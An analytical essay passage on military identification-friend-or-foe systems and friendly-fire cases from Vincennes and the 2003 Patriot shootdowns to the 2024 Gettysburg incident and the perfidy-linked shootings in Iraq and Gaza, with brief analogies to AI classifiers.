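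A friendly aircraft with an out-of-date key cannot give the right answer, but some US Army air-defence units in Europe complained that handling the keys was so burdensome that it stifled their training with the equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment suspected that the units' attitude was part of the problem, because the keys had only a low security classification.

Many crews switched their transponders off to avoid being tracked. Several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had done so in Vietnam as soon as they entered enemy airspace, and others described doing the same on later missions around the Mediterranean. They feared that enemy challenges, or even friendly ones, would trigger a reply and reveal them. The Office does not report whether any enemy had tracked them this way. But an enemy who frightens crews into switching off their transponders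 gets much the same result as one who jams the equipment, because the crews lose their protection against friendly gunners.

The Defense Science Board (1996), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, heard concerns that even a fairly unsophisticated adversary could defeat Mark XII's encryption. It argued that a crew needs its transponder most when many friendly forces are ready to shoot, and can sensibly switch it off when most nearby weapons are the enemy's. This reduces the risk of both friendly and enemy fire if the crew knows whose weapons are nearby and remembers to switch the transponder back on.

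Secrecy also made it difficult to protect allies. An ally needs compatible equipment as well as the current key. The United States can change the key after a war, but it cannot take back what the ally has learned from the equipment. Syria fought on the American side in the Gulf War, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that such partners might be enemies in the next war. It suggested a simpler version of the system that the United States could share more freely. The alternative was to give each country its own area to defend and take special care at the boundaries.

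Mark XV was supposed to solve most of the technical problems. It would have changed codes as often as every second, so a recorded signal would have stopped working almost at once. It would also have spread each pulse over many frequencies and made replies no stronger than necessary, to make them harder to intercept. The US Navy had shown in flight tests in the late 1960s that rapid code changes were feasible. But the United States cancelled Mark XV in December 1990 because of its growing complexity and cost. Planners wanted at least 17,000 sets, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the price would have prevented them from equipping every vehicle. Identity checks for AI users have a similar problem, because a credential that is harder to copy protects only the legitimate users who can obtain it.

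The case for a replacement was weaker than the list of possible attacks suggests. In a January 1995 memorandum that the Defense Science Board reprinted, the four US armed services said that the alternatives they had studied would improve operational effectiveness only marginally, at an estimated cost of $3.5 billion. They preferred gradual upgrades, including better encryption. They would probably have valued the alternatives more if enemy aircraft had regularly passed as friends.

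Mode 4's eventual successor was Mode 5, which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered developed in 1995 and NATO adopted as a standard in 2002, according to the trade magazine European Security & Defence. Mode 5 changes its code every few seconds instead of once a day and uses the time of day as part of the check. It also works at longer range and can report an aircraft's identity and position. The magazine's account of these advantages relies partly on a manufacturer and a consultant, but changing the code more often clearly improves protection against replayed signals.

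Mode 5 is incompatible with Mode 4, so friendly aircraft cannot identify themselves with it until they get new equipment. NATO withdrew its certification of Mode 4 on 30 June 2020, but as of January 2022 it would not predict when all its members would finish installing Mode 5. India and South Africa were still using Mode 4. Better codes also cannot help an aircraft whose equipment has failed. Such a failure was partly to blame when an American Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado in 2003.

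Encryption and rapid code changes were thus mainly answers to attacks that engineers could foresee. Neither the Office's account of the equipment nor the Defense Science Board's gives an example of an enemy aircraft surviving by faking a Mark XII reply. Secrecy may hide such cases, so their absence is only weak evidence that they never happened. Designers kept the exception for aircraft that answer correctly, but made the correct answer harder to fake. The harm to friendly forces came from the growing number of ways a friend could fail to give that answer.

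### Certainty, speed and secrecy

Commanders can reduce mistakes by requiring several signs to agree. In the Gulf War, according to the Defense Science Board, a fighter pilot needed three things before firing at an aircraft: no friendly reply, positive evidence that it was hostile, such as its radar emissions, and confirmation from another source, such as a radar plane. American and allied forces shot down none of their own aircraft, but they met little opposition in the air, so this was not a severe test of the rule.

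The rule restricted forces that could not meet it. The Board says F-18 fighters stayed out of the air battle because they lacked the necessary equipment, although two of them shot down Iraqi fighters on the first day. The United States later planned to spend more than $200 million on fitting interrogators to 450 F-18s. Patriot batteries had standing orders to hold their fire against aircraft. They shot down no friendly aircraft, even though many strayed into areas the Army was defending, but the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that Patriot also played essentially no part in defence against aircraft.

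The Office used a calculation to show the benefit of combining signs. If one test wrongly classes 10% of friends as hostile, and a second test with the same error rate checks every aircraft that fails the first, only 1% of friends will fail both. This assumes the errors are independent. Battle damage could break a transponder and alter the aircraft's radar signature at the same time, so the real figure may be higher. Firing only when both tests indicate an enemy also spares more enemies. If each test wrongly cleared 10% of enemies, a crew following this rule would not fire on 19% of them.

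Some tests work without a transponder or any other cooperation from the aircraft. A jet engine's spinning blades slightly change the frequency of a radar echo, and the pattern can reveal the type of engine. But the engine type doesn't show who owns the aircraft. The civilian Boeing 757 and the military C-17 transport use the same engine, and enemies and allies may also fly the same aircraft, as Iraq and France did in the Gulf War. An enemy who learned which features the computer looked for could try to hide or alter them, so the United States would have to keep the method secret, even from some allies. In exercises, a few per cent of the aircraft that such methods identified as hostile were friendly. The Office warned that in a war where nearly everything in the air is friendly, even that rate could cause as many friendly losses as the enemy does.

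More checks take time that a crew may not have. Patriot batteries relied on higher command to positively identify enemies, and in a large battle the requests could overload the data networks. Crews of short-range guns have even less time, because a jet is almost overhead before they can engage it. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that, in training, crews of the shortest-range weapons had the highest rate of identification errors. Gunners were also much more likely to judge an aircraft hostile if the previous one had attacked them. Like the gunners off Sicily, they became stricter even though no enemy had imitated a friend.

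An aircraft's route can also identify it as friendly. Missile units often defended a strip of airspace that commanders had closed to friendly aircraft, so crews could treat anything inside it as hostile. Friendly aircraft crossed the strip through undefended corridors. An enemy could pass as friendly without knowing any code by watching where these aircraft flew and following them. Commanders therefore had to move the corridors frequently, and a pilot who missed the latest change could fly into the defended strip and be treated as an enemy.

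Civilian aircraft cannot rely on secret military codes to identify themselves, because air traffic controllers in every country need to read their replies. The Defense Science Board counted about 183,000 civilian aircraft with transponders that used the same frequencies as Mark XII, compared with about 14,500 military transponders. An enemy with similar equipment could send the same reply as an airliner, so the reply helps protect the airliner only if a military crew is willing to trust it anyway.

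Because every method has such gaps, the Defense Science Board concluded that fratricide "can never be entirely prevented" and that forces should reduce it to a practical minimum. *Fratricide in Air-Land Operations* (Cruz, 1996), a study of air attacks on friendly ground troops, reached the same conclusion. The Board added that the rule that minimizes fratricide usually doesn't minimize total casualties, because forces that hold their fire lose more people to the enemy.

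### How people use an imperfect aid

Even a well-designed sign can fail if people misunderstand it. Dzindolet (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, considered aids that let a soldier send a microwave or laser signal to a target and get a reply if the target is a friend. Soldiers can misuse such an aid by relying on it too much, or disuse it by relying on it too little. For example, a gunner misuses the aid by assuming that every target that doesn't reply is an enemy.

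*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) describes tests of two kinds of aid, carried out for Defence R&D Canada. In the first experiment, 24 volunteers, mostly staff and students, guarded a checkpoint as soldiers in a modified video game. Computer-controlled figures appeared one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot only the enemies, whom they could recognise by uniform, weapon, walk and whether they were aiming a rifle. Each volunteer did this without an aid, with a light on the rifle that turned blue when they challenged a friend, and with a hand-held map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots.

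The volunteers shot significantly more of the enemies and significantly fewer of the friends with either aid than without one. The two aids did not differ significantly on either measure. In signal detection terms, both improved sensitivity.

But the experiment could not show whether people confuse "unknown" with "enemy". It included no civilians and no friends with broken transponders, so treating an unlit light as an enemy was always correct. People had been very cautious in earlier trials, so Bryant and Smith also encouraged the volunteers to shoot by telling them that the enemies were on their way to attack an orphanage.

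In their second experiment, 24 volunteers used the map, but in two of the four rounds its information was ten seconds old. A friend who had moved during that time appeared in the wrong place, and the map showed nobody where he actually stood. The volunteers shot significantly more friends in the delayed rounds than in the others. They hit more than 90% of the enemies throughout, and the delay did not significantly change that rate.

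Telling the volunteers about the delay made no significant difference to how many friends they shot. Bryant and Smith found that the delay made people more willing to shoot at anyone. They did not find that it significantly reduced people's ability to tell friends from enemies, though a test with so few people could have missed such an effect. The volunteers most likely took the absence of a blue dot as a sign of an enemy, even when they knew that the map was out of date. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the result, because the error rate returned to about its original level in the last round, when the map was accurate again.

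Telling people how often the aid is right may be more useful than a general warning. In similar simulations, people adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately when they knew how reliable the aid was. The wording of the aid's answer may also matter. Bryant and Smith describe the Battlefield Combat Identification System, an American system for ground vehicles that showed a light in the gunner's sight when a friend replied. If no reply came, the gunner heard a voice message that the target was unknown.

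## What investigations of air-defence shootdowns found

If enemies who pose as friends make air defences fire on anyone not proven friendly, official investigations of mistaken shootdowns should contain signs of it. Investigators can usually examine recordings and question the crew, and they have to explain why someone fired on a harmless target. Four facts about each case help test the claim: how the crew treated an unidentified target, whether an adversary had exploited an exception, whether commanders had widened the rule for firing in response, and what the investigators blamed.

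### A bomber that looked like a missile

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado bomber as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the loss.

The battery's main job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, Patriot units had no role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The battery's computer identified such missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. ZG710 met these criteria when it began its descent. The crew had about a minute to decide what to do.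 They saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, sent an IFF challenge, got no answer and fired.

The Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry criticised the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles as "very broad" because they covered the many such missiles available around the world. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, gives a likely reason for the breadth. Patriot units operate all over the world, so the system has to recognise missiles with very different flight characteristics. Broad criteria make a crew less likely to miss an unfamiliar missile, but more friendly aircraft will fit them. AI developers accept a similar trade-off when they give a classifier a safety margin. Broad criteria can make sense even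 if no enemy imitates friendly aircraft, and the Ministry's summary mentions no Iraqi attempt to do so.

Coalition aircraft used two IFF formats over Iraq, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Board concluded that ZG710's own IFF had a fault, probably a failed power supply. Some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit, so the crew had no reason to suspect a fault. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times, but the Board found no firm evidence that the equipment answered any challenge during the mission. Crews had procedures for returning without IFF, but they could follow them only if they knew it had failed.

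The battery was also working largely alone because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. ZG710 was the second of a pair, and the other Tornado's IFF was working, according to an analysis in The Cove, an Australian Army website. If the crew had known the two were flying together, they would have had good reason to doubt the computer.

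The Cove also says that the battery was under weapons tight, a default-allow order. The order did not protect ZG710, because the computer had already classed it as a missile and the rules of engagement let the crew fire on one in self-defence. Investigators in both countries found that the crew had followed the rules. The American inquiry concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Board listed the rules among the causes because they were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft.

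Training made it harder for the crew to catch the computer's mistake. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They trained against generic threats and got little practice at recognising false alarms. The Board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Three of the eight published recommendations aimed to make identification friend or foe (IFF) more reliable. The Board asked for more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to complete a real challenge and reply after take-off, and wanted the Tornado modified so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. The other five dealt with coordinating airspace and with sharing and following up the findings.

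### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The following week, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, according to SpaceNews. According to the Defense Science Board's summary, the battery had classified this aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a Patriot battery locked its radar on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

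The Board blamed three broad weaknesses. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting repair. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery isolated. Patriot also worked largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust its software. The Board said heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but Iraq launched few missiles.

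In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. The units shot down only roughly one in every 20,000 flights, but two of the eleven targets they engaged were friendly. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned of this danger in wars where nearly everything in the air is friendly. The same arithmetic applies to an AI classifier that looks for rare attacks among mostly harmless requests.

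Patriot crews shot down no friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, when they were under orders to hold their fire against aircraft. In 2003, three airmen died because a computer had classified their aircraft as missiles. A rule against firing on aircraft protects them only if the crew or the computer recognises them as aircraft.

The Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing Mode 4 and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon weapons-testing chief quoted by SpaceNews, thought operators could have more say without adding much time. But Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, hoped the Pentagon would avoid major changes that slowed future operations, and said Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives. The British finding about ZG710 supports Coyle, since a short delay would probably have revealed the error.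 However, a crew that waits for a real anti-radiation missile to change course may be killed. The Board also rated eight of Patriot's nine missile-defence engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the incoming missiles did any damage.

The broad criteria were based on missiles that might appear somewhere in the world, and the automation was suited to a heavy attack that did not happen. Neither the British nor the American summary attributes the criteria to an adversary who had learned to look friendly.

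### USS Stark and USS Vincennes

Two disasters in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War come closer to the claimed pattern, because American commanders changed their rules between them. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The United States was not at war with Iraq. An American radar plane had warned the ship that an Iraqi Mirage was approaching, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, so the crew knew whose aircraft it was.

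According to the Pentagon's account, reported in the Los Angeles Times (1987), Iraq by default treated any ship as hostile inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign shipping, and the pilot felt sure that his target was in that zone. American tracking data put the Stark 10 to 15 nautical miles outside it. The attack therefore involved a miss by the Americans, who left a dangerous aircraft alone, and apparently a false alarm by the Iraqis, who mistook a neutral ship for an enemy. On that account, the pilot had not exploited American restraint by pretending to be harmless.

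The United States revised its rules of engagement after the attack. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) opens with a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote that the revised rules had "clarified" commanders' authority to protect themselves when someone showed hostile intent. He avoided calling the new rules looser, but said they emphasised that commanders did not have to be shot at before responding. In September 1987 the United States also reissued a notice that required aircraft in the Gulf to be ready to identify themselves and state their intentions, and warned that failing to answer could put them at risk.

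On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. The ship's crew first labelled the airliner "unidentified assumed hostile". They then detected a reply in Mode 2, a military format, with a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not transmitting in Mode 2. The operator had first set the equipment to listen around the airfield, and its range setting did not follow the airliner automatically, so the reply may have come from another aircraft. Some of the crew also reported that the airliner was descending, although it was climbing. The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings. The captain, who had less than five minutes to decide, shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

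Crowe did not think the mistaken identification of the aircraft as an F-14 was critical. He argued that without it, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If he was right, the default mattered more than the misidentification. He also wrote that the captain could suspect the aircraft of joining the gunboats' attack "until proved otherwise", which puts the burden of proof on the aircraft.

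The airliner showed two signs that might have met that burden. It was replying in Mode 3, which civilian aircraft use, and it was inside a recognised air corridor. Crowe gave both little weight, writing that an attacker could easily camouflage his identity by replying in Mode 3 or not replying at all, and would probably prefer to fly in a corridor if it confused his target. Corridors also covered more than half of the Gulf, so many aircraft would be inside one whatever their purpose.

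Crowe's only example of Iranian concealment does not involve a civilian code. On 18 April 1988, Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened American forces had sent no IFF reply in any mode all day. This shows that an aircraft sending no reply could be a threat, but not that Iranian fighters imitated airliners. If attackers usually stayed silent, a Mode 3 reply would have been better evidence of innocence, though one day's behaviour is too little to establish a habit. Secret intelligence may have contained other examples, but in his published review Crowe discounted the civilian signs because of what an attacker could do, without citing a case in which Iran had done it.

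A commander can reasonably act on the fear of an impostor before one has ever succeeded, since he might lose his ship if he waits for the first success. But Crowe's review also gives reasons for firing that have nothing to do with imitation. American intelligence had received reports of Iranian plans for suicide attacks and had warned of an unusual assault around 4 July. F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. The aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute, and the captain wanted to act before it came within ten miles. These facts made an attack seem more likely, left less time for checking, and increased the likely harm of failing to stop an attack, a danger any captain would have known from the attack on the Stark.

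Crowe was not a neutral judge, since he defended the captain's decision as the only prudent one and held Iran principally responsible. His first account of the shooting also contained serious errors. He said the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor, but the investigators found it was climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. His argument about the default is still useful as a senior officer's explanation of how the Navy expected a captain to treat an aircraft that had not been shown to be harmless.

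The remedies officials announced dealt mainly with how crews handled information. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Secretary of Defense promised changes to the displays that show approaching targets, and psychological testing for their operators. Crowe suggested displaying plainly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

### A cruiser that fired on its own carrier's jets

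In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18 Super Hornets as they returned to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before a missile hit it. A second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, had attacked the ships that night with drones and cruise missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the first jet for another cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

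The Navy published its investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that people aboard the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Someone had tagged the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". The investigators blamed this partly on "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16, a network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, were working properly.

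Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF had several intermittent faults, including stale information on the display and replies it failed to match with the right aircraft. The crew on duty did not know that IFF was failing. Like Bryant and Smith's volunteers with the delayed map, they relied on an aid that no longer showed where all friendly forces were.

Other sources of information were weak. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having radar trouble. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group, and its crew did not help plan that day's strikes on Yemen. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. It spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the combat system and began 15 training initiatives.

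The investigators still held the captain responsible, concluding that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. They also criticised over-reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The Patriot crew in 2003 had also trusted their system, but they had followed their rules, and the British Board faulted the rules. A Navy officer told reporters that key members of the Gettysburg's crew had failed to take steps that would have prevented the shooting. This suggests that the problem was more a failure to apply existing protections than a default that was too harsh.

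After someone reported over the radio that the ship was shooting at friendly aircraft, the battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire. The ship targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, so the crew had good reason to expect missiles. Constant attack can make people readier to see a threat, as it did with the gunners off Sicily. But *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, weak cohesion in the carrier group and a crew that did too little to challenge mistakes. It does not mention Houthi attackers posing as American aircraft or any rule the Navy had tightened because of such a trick.

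### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

There is much less evidence about the three American F-15E fighters that went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran. All six crew members survived. The latest official account appears to be US Central Command's statement from the same day, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). According to the statement, Kuwaiti air defences shot the aircraft down by mistake during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, and the cause was "under investigation".

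Officials did not say which Kuwaiti unit had fired (Jennings, 2026, *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti 'friendly fire', crews eject*). The next day, the Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three F-15Es with three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Rogoway (2026), writing for TWZ, thought the visible damage and the survival of the crews were consistent with small air-to-air missiles, but could not confirm the story. Air & Space Forces Magazine published a similar report, citing people familiar with the matter, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). The Journal and Air & Space Forces Magazine may have relied on the same initial reports, and neither account explains why the pilot would have fired.

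On 17 June, Iranian state television broadcast an interview with three pilots who said they had flown two F-5 fighters into Kuwait below 50 feet, without using their radios, and bombed an American army camp. They claimed the raid so confused the Kuwaiti military that one of its fighters shot down the F-15Es. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reported the interview and described the story of the lone Kuwaiti F/A-18 as uncorroborated.

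CENTCOM's statement that Iranian aircraft were attacking supports part of the pilots' account. But the pilots could not easily have known what a Kuwaiti pilot or gunner was thinking, and Iran gains from taking credit for the loss of three American fighters. The dates may not match either. The pilots spoke of the second day of the war, 1 March, but the F-15Es went down at about seven in the morning on 2 March, Kuwaiti time. Even if their account is true, it describes aircraft hiding from radar, not trying to pass as American. Such a raid could make defenders more willing to fire without making a friendly IFF reply less trustworthy.

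Nobody outside the investigation can yet say whether the F-15Es' transponders worked, whether anyone challenged the jets or which rules the Kuwaiti forces were following. The explanation for the crash of an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 is also provisional. *Another American aircraft brought down F-16* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that the military's preliminary assessment attributes the crash to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft.

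### Feared threats, broken equipment and the missing impostors

| Loss | How the defenders treated the target | Imitation by an adversary | Rule widened because of imitation | What officials blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado and F/A-18, 2003 | As a hostile missile, once it met the computer's criteria | None reported | No sign of it | Broad criteria (for the Tornado), poor IFF, isolation, automation and training |
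| Iran Air 655, 1988 | As "unidentified assumed hostile" | Considered possible, with no example given | No; the revision followed the attack on the Stark | Iran's conduct, crew errors under pressure |
| Super Hornet, 2024 | As an unknown, then as a cruise missile | None reported | No sign of it | The captain's decision, weak training and teamwork, faulty IFF and Link 16 |
| Three F-15Es, 2026 | Not public | Not established | Not public | Nothing yet |

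The revision of the rules after the Stark is the only clear case here of commanders widening their authority to fire in response to an attack. They did so after a single miss, without any evidence that attackers had made a protected sign worthless. After the false alarms, officials mostly tried to give crews better information through improved displays, IFF and communications, although the Defense Science Board also wanted people to have more control over Patriot's decisions. These few cases suggest that a miss pushes commanders to change the default, while a false alarm more often leads to fixes to the system. If so, rules would tend to become stricter over time even if adversaries never imitated anyone.

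Equipment failures also made the existing rules harsher in practice. ZG710 lost its protection when its transponder failed, and the two Super Hornets lost theirs when the Gettysburg's systems failed to identify them. Researchers who counted only the friendly aircraft fired on could mistake either failure for a change of policy.

Friendly-fire investigations probably understate how often enemies imitate friends, because they begin when someone fires on a harmless target. When an enemy passes as a friend and attacks successfully, the defenders have missed a real threat, which leads to a different kind of inquiry and may stay secret. All these cases except the Stark began with a false alarm. The absence of proven impostors is therefore evidence against imitation having caused these particular shootings, but it is much weaker evidence of how often enemies use protected signs. A better test would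 start with attacks in which someone did abuse such a sign and examine how the defenders treated the next person who showed it.

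## Shootings that followed the abuse of white flags and civilian status

Soldiers on the ground rely on signs such as civilian clothes or a white flag, which are far easier to copy than a coded transponder reply. In Iraq in 2003 and Gaza in 2023, soldiers who had met or heard of enemies posing as harmless people later shot people who were harmless. These cases test the claim better than mistaken shootdowns do, because reports of deception came before the shootings.

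### What the law calls perfidy

The law of war allows many kinds of trickery, including camouflage, decoys and flying low to hide from radar, as the Iranian F-5 pilots said they did. But Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, bans killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy, according to the definition reproduced by the war-crimes legal resource Case Matrix Network, means convincing an enemy that the law of war protects him, or requires him to protect someone else, "with intent to betray that confidence". Feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status can qualify.

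CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war* quotes the Red Cross's commentary on the customary rule against perfidy, which says an act is perfidy only if the enemy's confidence rests on a situation that requires legal protection. A soldier who waves a white flag and then shoots commits perfidy because the law required the other side to hold its fire.

*Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* says the ban on perfidy exists to stop false claims of protection from eroding the law. *Law-of-War Perfidy* similarly says the ban sustains fighters' faith in the law. A soldier takes a risk when he spares a man with a white flag, and he is less likely to take it if he expects the flag to be false, so each false surrender endangers people who truly want to surrender.

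The law punishes people who fake protected status but keeps the protection. Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Ground War* documents Iraqi abuses in 2003 and says they did not release the other side from its duty to tell fighters from civilians. It adds that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. On this reading, the legal rule remains default-allow even after the enemy abuses it.

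### A taxi and a van near Najaf

American soldiers carried a card of written rules into Iraq in March 2003. According to Human Rights Watch's *Off Target*, the card required "positive identification", meaning reasonable certainty that a target was a legitimate military one. A soldier without that certainty had to ask the next higher commander.

Iraqi fighters soon exploited this restraint. Synovitz (2003), a reporter travelling with the US 3rd Infantry Division, described about 20 men in civilian robes who waved at an American column as if pleased to see it. The Americans hesitated until they saw grenade launchers in the men's trucks. Iraqi paramedics told Human Rights Watch that fighters had ridden into battle in ambulances. Iraq's information minister denied that soldiers were disguising themselves and said that teachers and engineers had taken up arms. Whichever account was true, American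 soldiers could rely less on clothing to identify civilians.

On 25 March, according to Synovitz, the Army widened its rules so that soldiers could treat anyone in civilian clothes as an enemy observer if that person watched troop movements while carrying a mobile phone. Mortar rounds had landed near an American column minutes after an Iraqi nearby made a phone call. Innocent onlookers with phones lost their protection because enemy scouts had looked like them.

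On 29 March an Iraqi army non-commissioned officer posing as a taxi driver (VOA, *The Geneva Convention and the Iraq War*, 2003) drove up to a roadblock north of Najaf. An accomplice was already there, complaining of a broken ankle and waiting for a taxi. When four soldiers came to inspect the taxi, the driver opened the boot and set off a bomb that killed the soldiers, the accomplice and himself. Glick, in *Four U.S. soldier killed by Iraqi suicide bomber*, reported the attack from the battalion that held the roadblock.

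For five days the battalion had been telling drivers to turn back before they reached the roadblock, but it had let some civilians through after inspection. After a bomber posed as a civilian, the battalion's commander, Scott Rutter, abolished that exception. Soldiers would count slowly to five and fire on any vehicle that had not turned round. He told Glick that his men knew "everyone moving south is to be considered hostile". Missing another bomber could kill several soldiers, so even a small chance of a second one was enough for Rutter to prefer the harsher rule, though one attack was little evidence that most civilian drivers were impostors.

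Two days later, about 20 miles further north, another battalion of the same division fired on a van carrying an Iraqi family. A reporter was listening to the company's radio. According to Branigan's *Warning was not enough to save lives*, Captain Ronny Johnson ordered a warning shot and then a round into the radiator. When the van kept coming, Johnson shouted at the platoon to stop it, and the platoon fired its 25-millimetre cannon. Johnson then accused the platoon leader of killing a family by not firing a warning shot soon enough. The platoon leader said he had fired two. US Central Command counted seven dead, and Branigan counted ten. Iraq Body Count's *Eleven by US gunfire in Najaf* records eleven, the number the family gave.

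The taxi bombing clearly affected how the soldiers saw the van. According to *You've just killed a family because you didn't fire a warning shot* (Whitaker, 2003), Johnson suspected a suicide bomber because every other vehicle had turned round, and one of the men who fired said he had thought the same. But the battalion had also been under mortar fire that day, which would have made the soldiers nervous even if no attacker had posed as a civilian.

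Bakhat Hassan, who lost three children, said an American leaflet had seemed to tell the family to leave home, according to the Irish Examiner's *Survivors describe horror of US checkpoint shooting*. The leaflet actually advised people to stay put. The family believed that soldiers at an earlier checkpoint had waved their van through. Hassan's father, who was driving, wore a pinstriped suit "to look American", but a gunner could hardly have seen it from a distance.

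American officials insisted that the rules of engagement had not changed. In the White House's *Centcom Operation Iraqi Freedom Briefing* (2003), Brigadier General Vincent Brooks spoke only of "increased vigilance" because of Iraqi tactics. Yet Whitaker reported new checkpoint procedures in response to the bombing, including searches of everyone in a vehicle, and quoted a Pentagon spokesman saying that "everyone is now seen as a combatant until proven otherwise". The written card still required positive identification, but troops were applying it more like a default-deny policy.

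US officials also said the soldiers who shot at the van were following orders not to let vehicles approach. It is unclear whether those orders came before or after the bombing. Brooks said investigations were under way, but the military does not appear to have published a finding on the van.

Spoken orders could depart further from the card. Junior soldiers who fought their way into Baghdad on 7 April told Human Rights Watch that their superiors had told them to "assume that all targets were hostile". Their brigade commander said he had told them not to assume this, and that some must have misunderstood. By the soldiers' account, this default lasted two days, after which they could fire only when fired upon.

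White flags kept some of their value on Johnson's road, even though the US Defense Secretary had accused Iraq of using them to set ambushes. Soon after the shooting, ten people carrying white flags, seven of them children, came down the road on foot. Johnson first ordered his men to send them away. He changed his mind when he heard that their house had been blown up and that they seemed to pose no threat, and he let them walk round his armoured vehicles. The soldiers had much more time to look at and question people on foot than they had had with the van.

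### Three hostages in Shejaiya

On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, killed three Israelis whom Hamas had taken hostage on 7 October. Yotam Haim, Samer Talalka and Alon Shamriz were walking shirtless, and one was waving a white flag. According to the Israeli army's own inquiry, *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023), a soldier with a limited view of them shot two dead. Commanders then ordered their troops to hold fire. About 15 minutes later, the battalion commander heard the third man shouting for help in Hebrew, repeated the order to hold fire and called to him to come out. Two soldiers who had not heard the order over the noise of a tank killed him.

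The army said that its soldiers had met enemy deceptions in the preceding days, including attempts to lure them into buildings rigged with explosives. It described three signs that its forces had suspected of being traps:

- On 10 December troops found a note reading "Help" in Hebrew beside the identity card of a Hamas member.
- On the same day, during a fight around a building, troops heard voices inside shouting "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew.
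- On 14 December a drone filmed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on another building. Blue barrels of a kind common at booby-trapped sites stood nearby.

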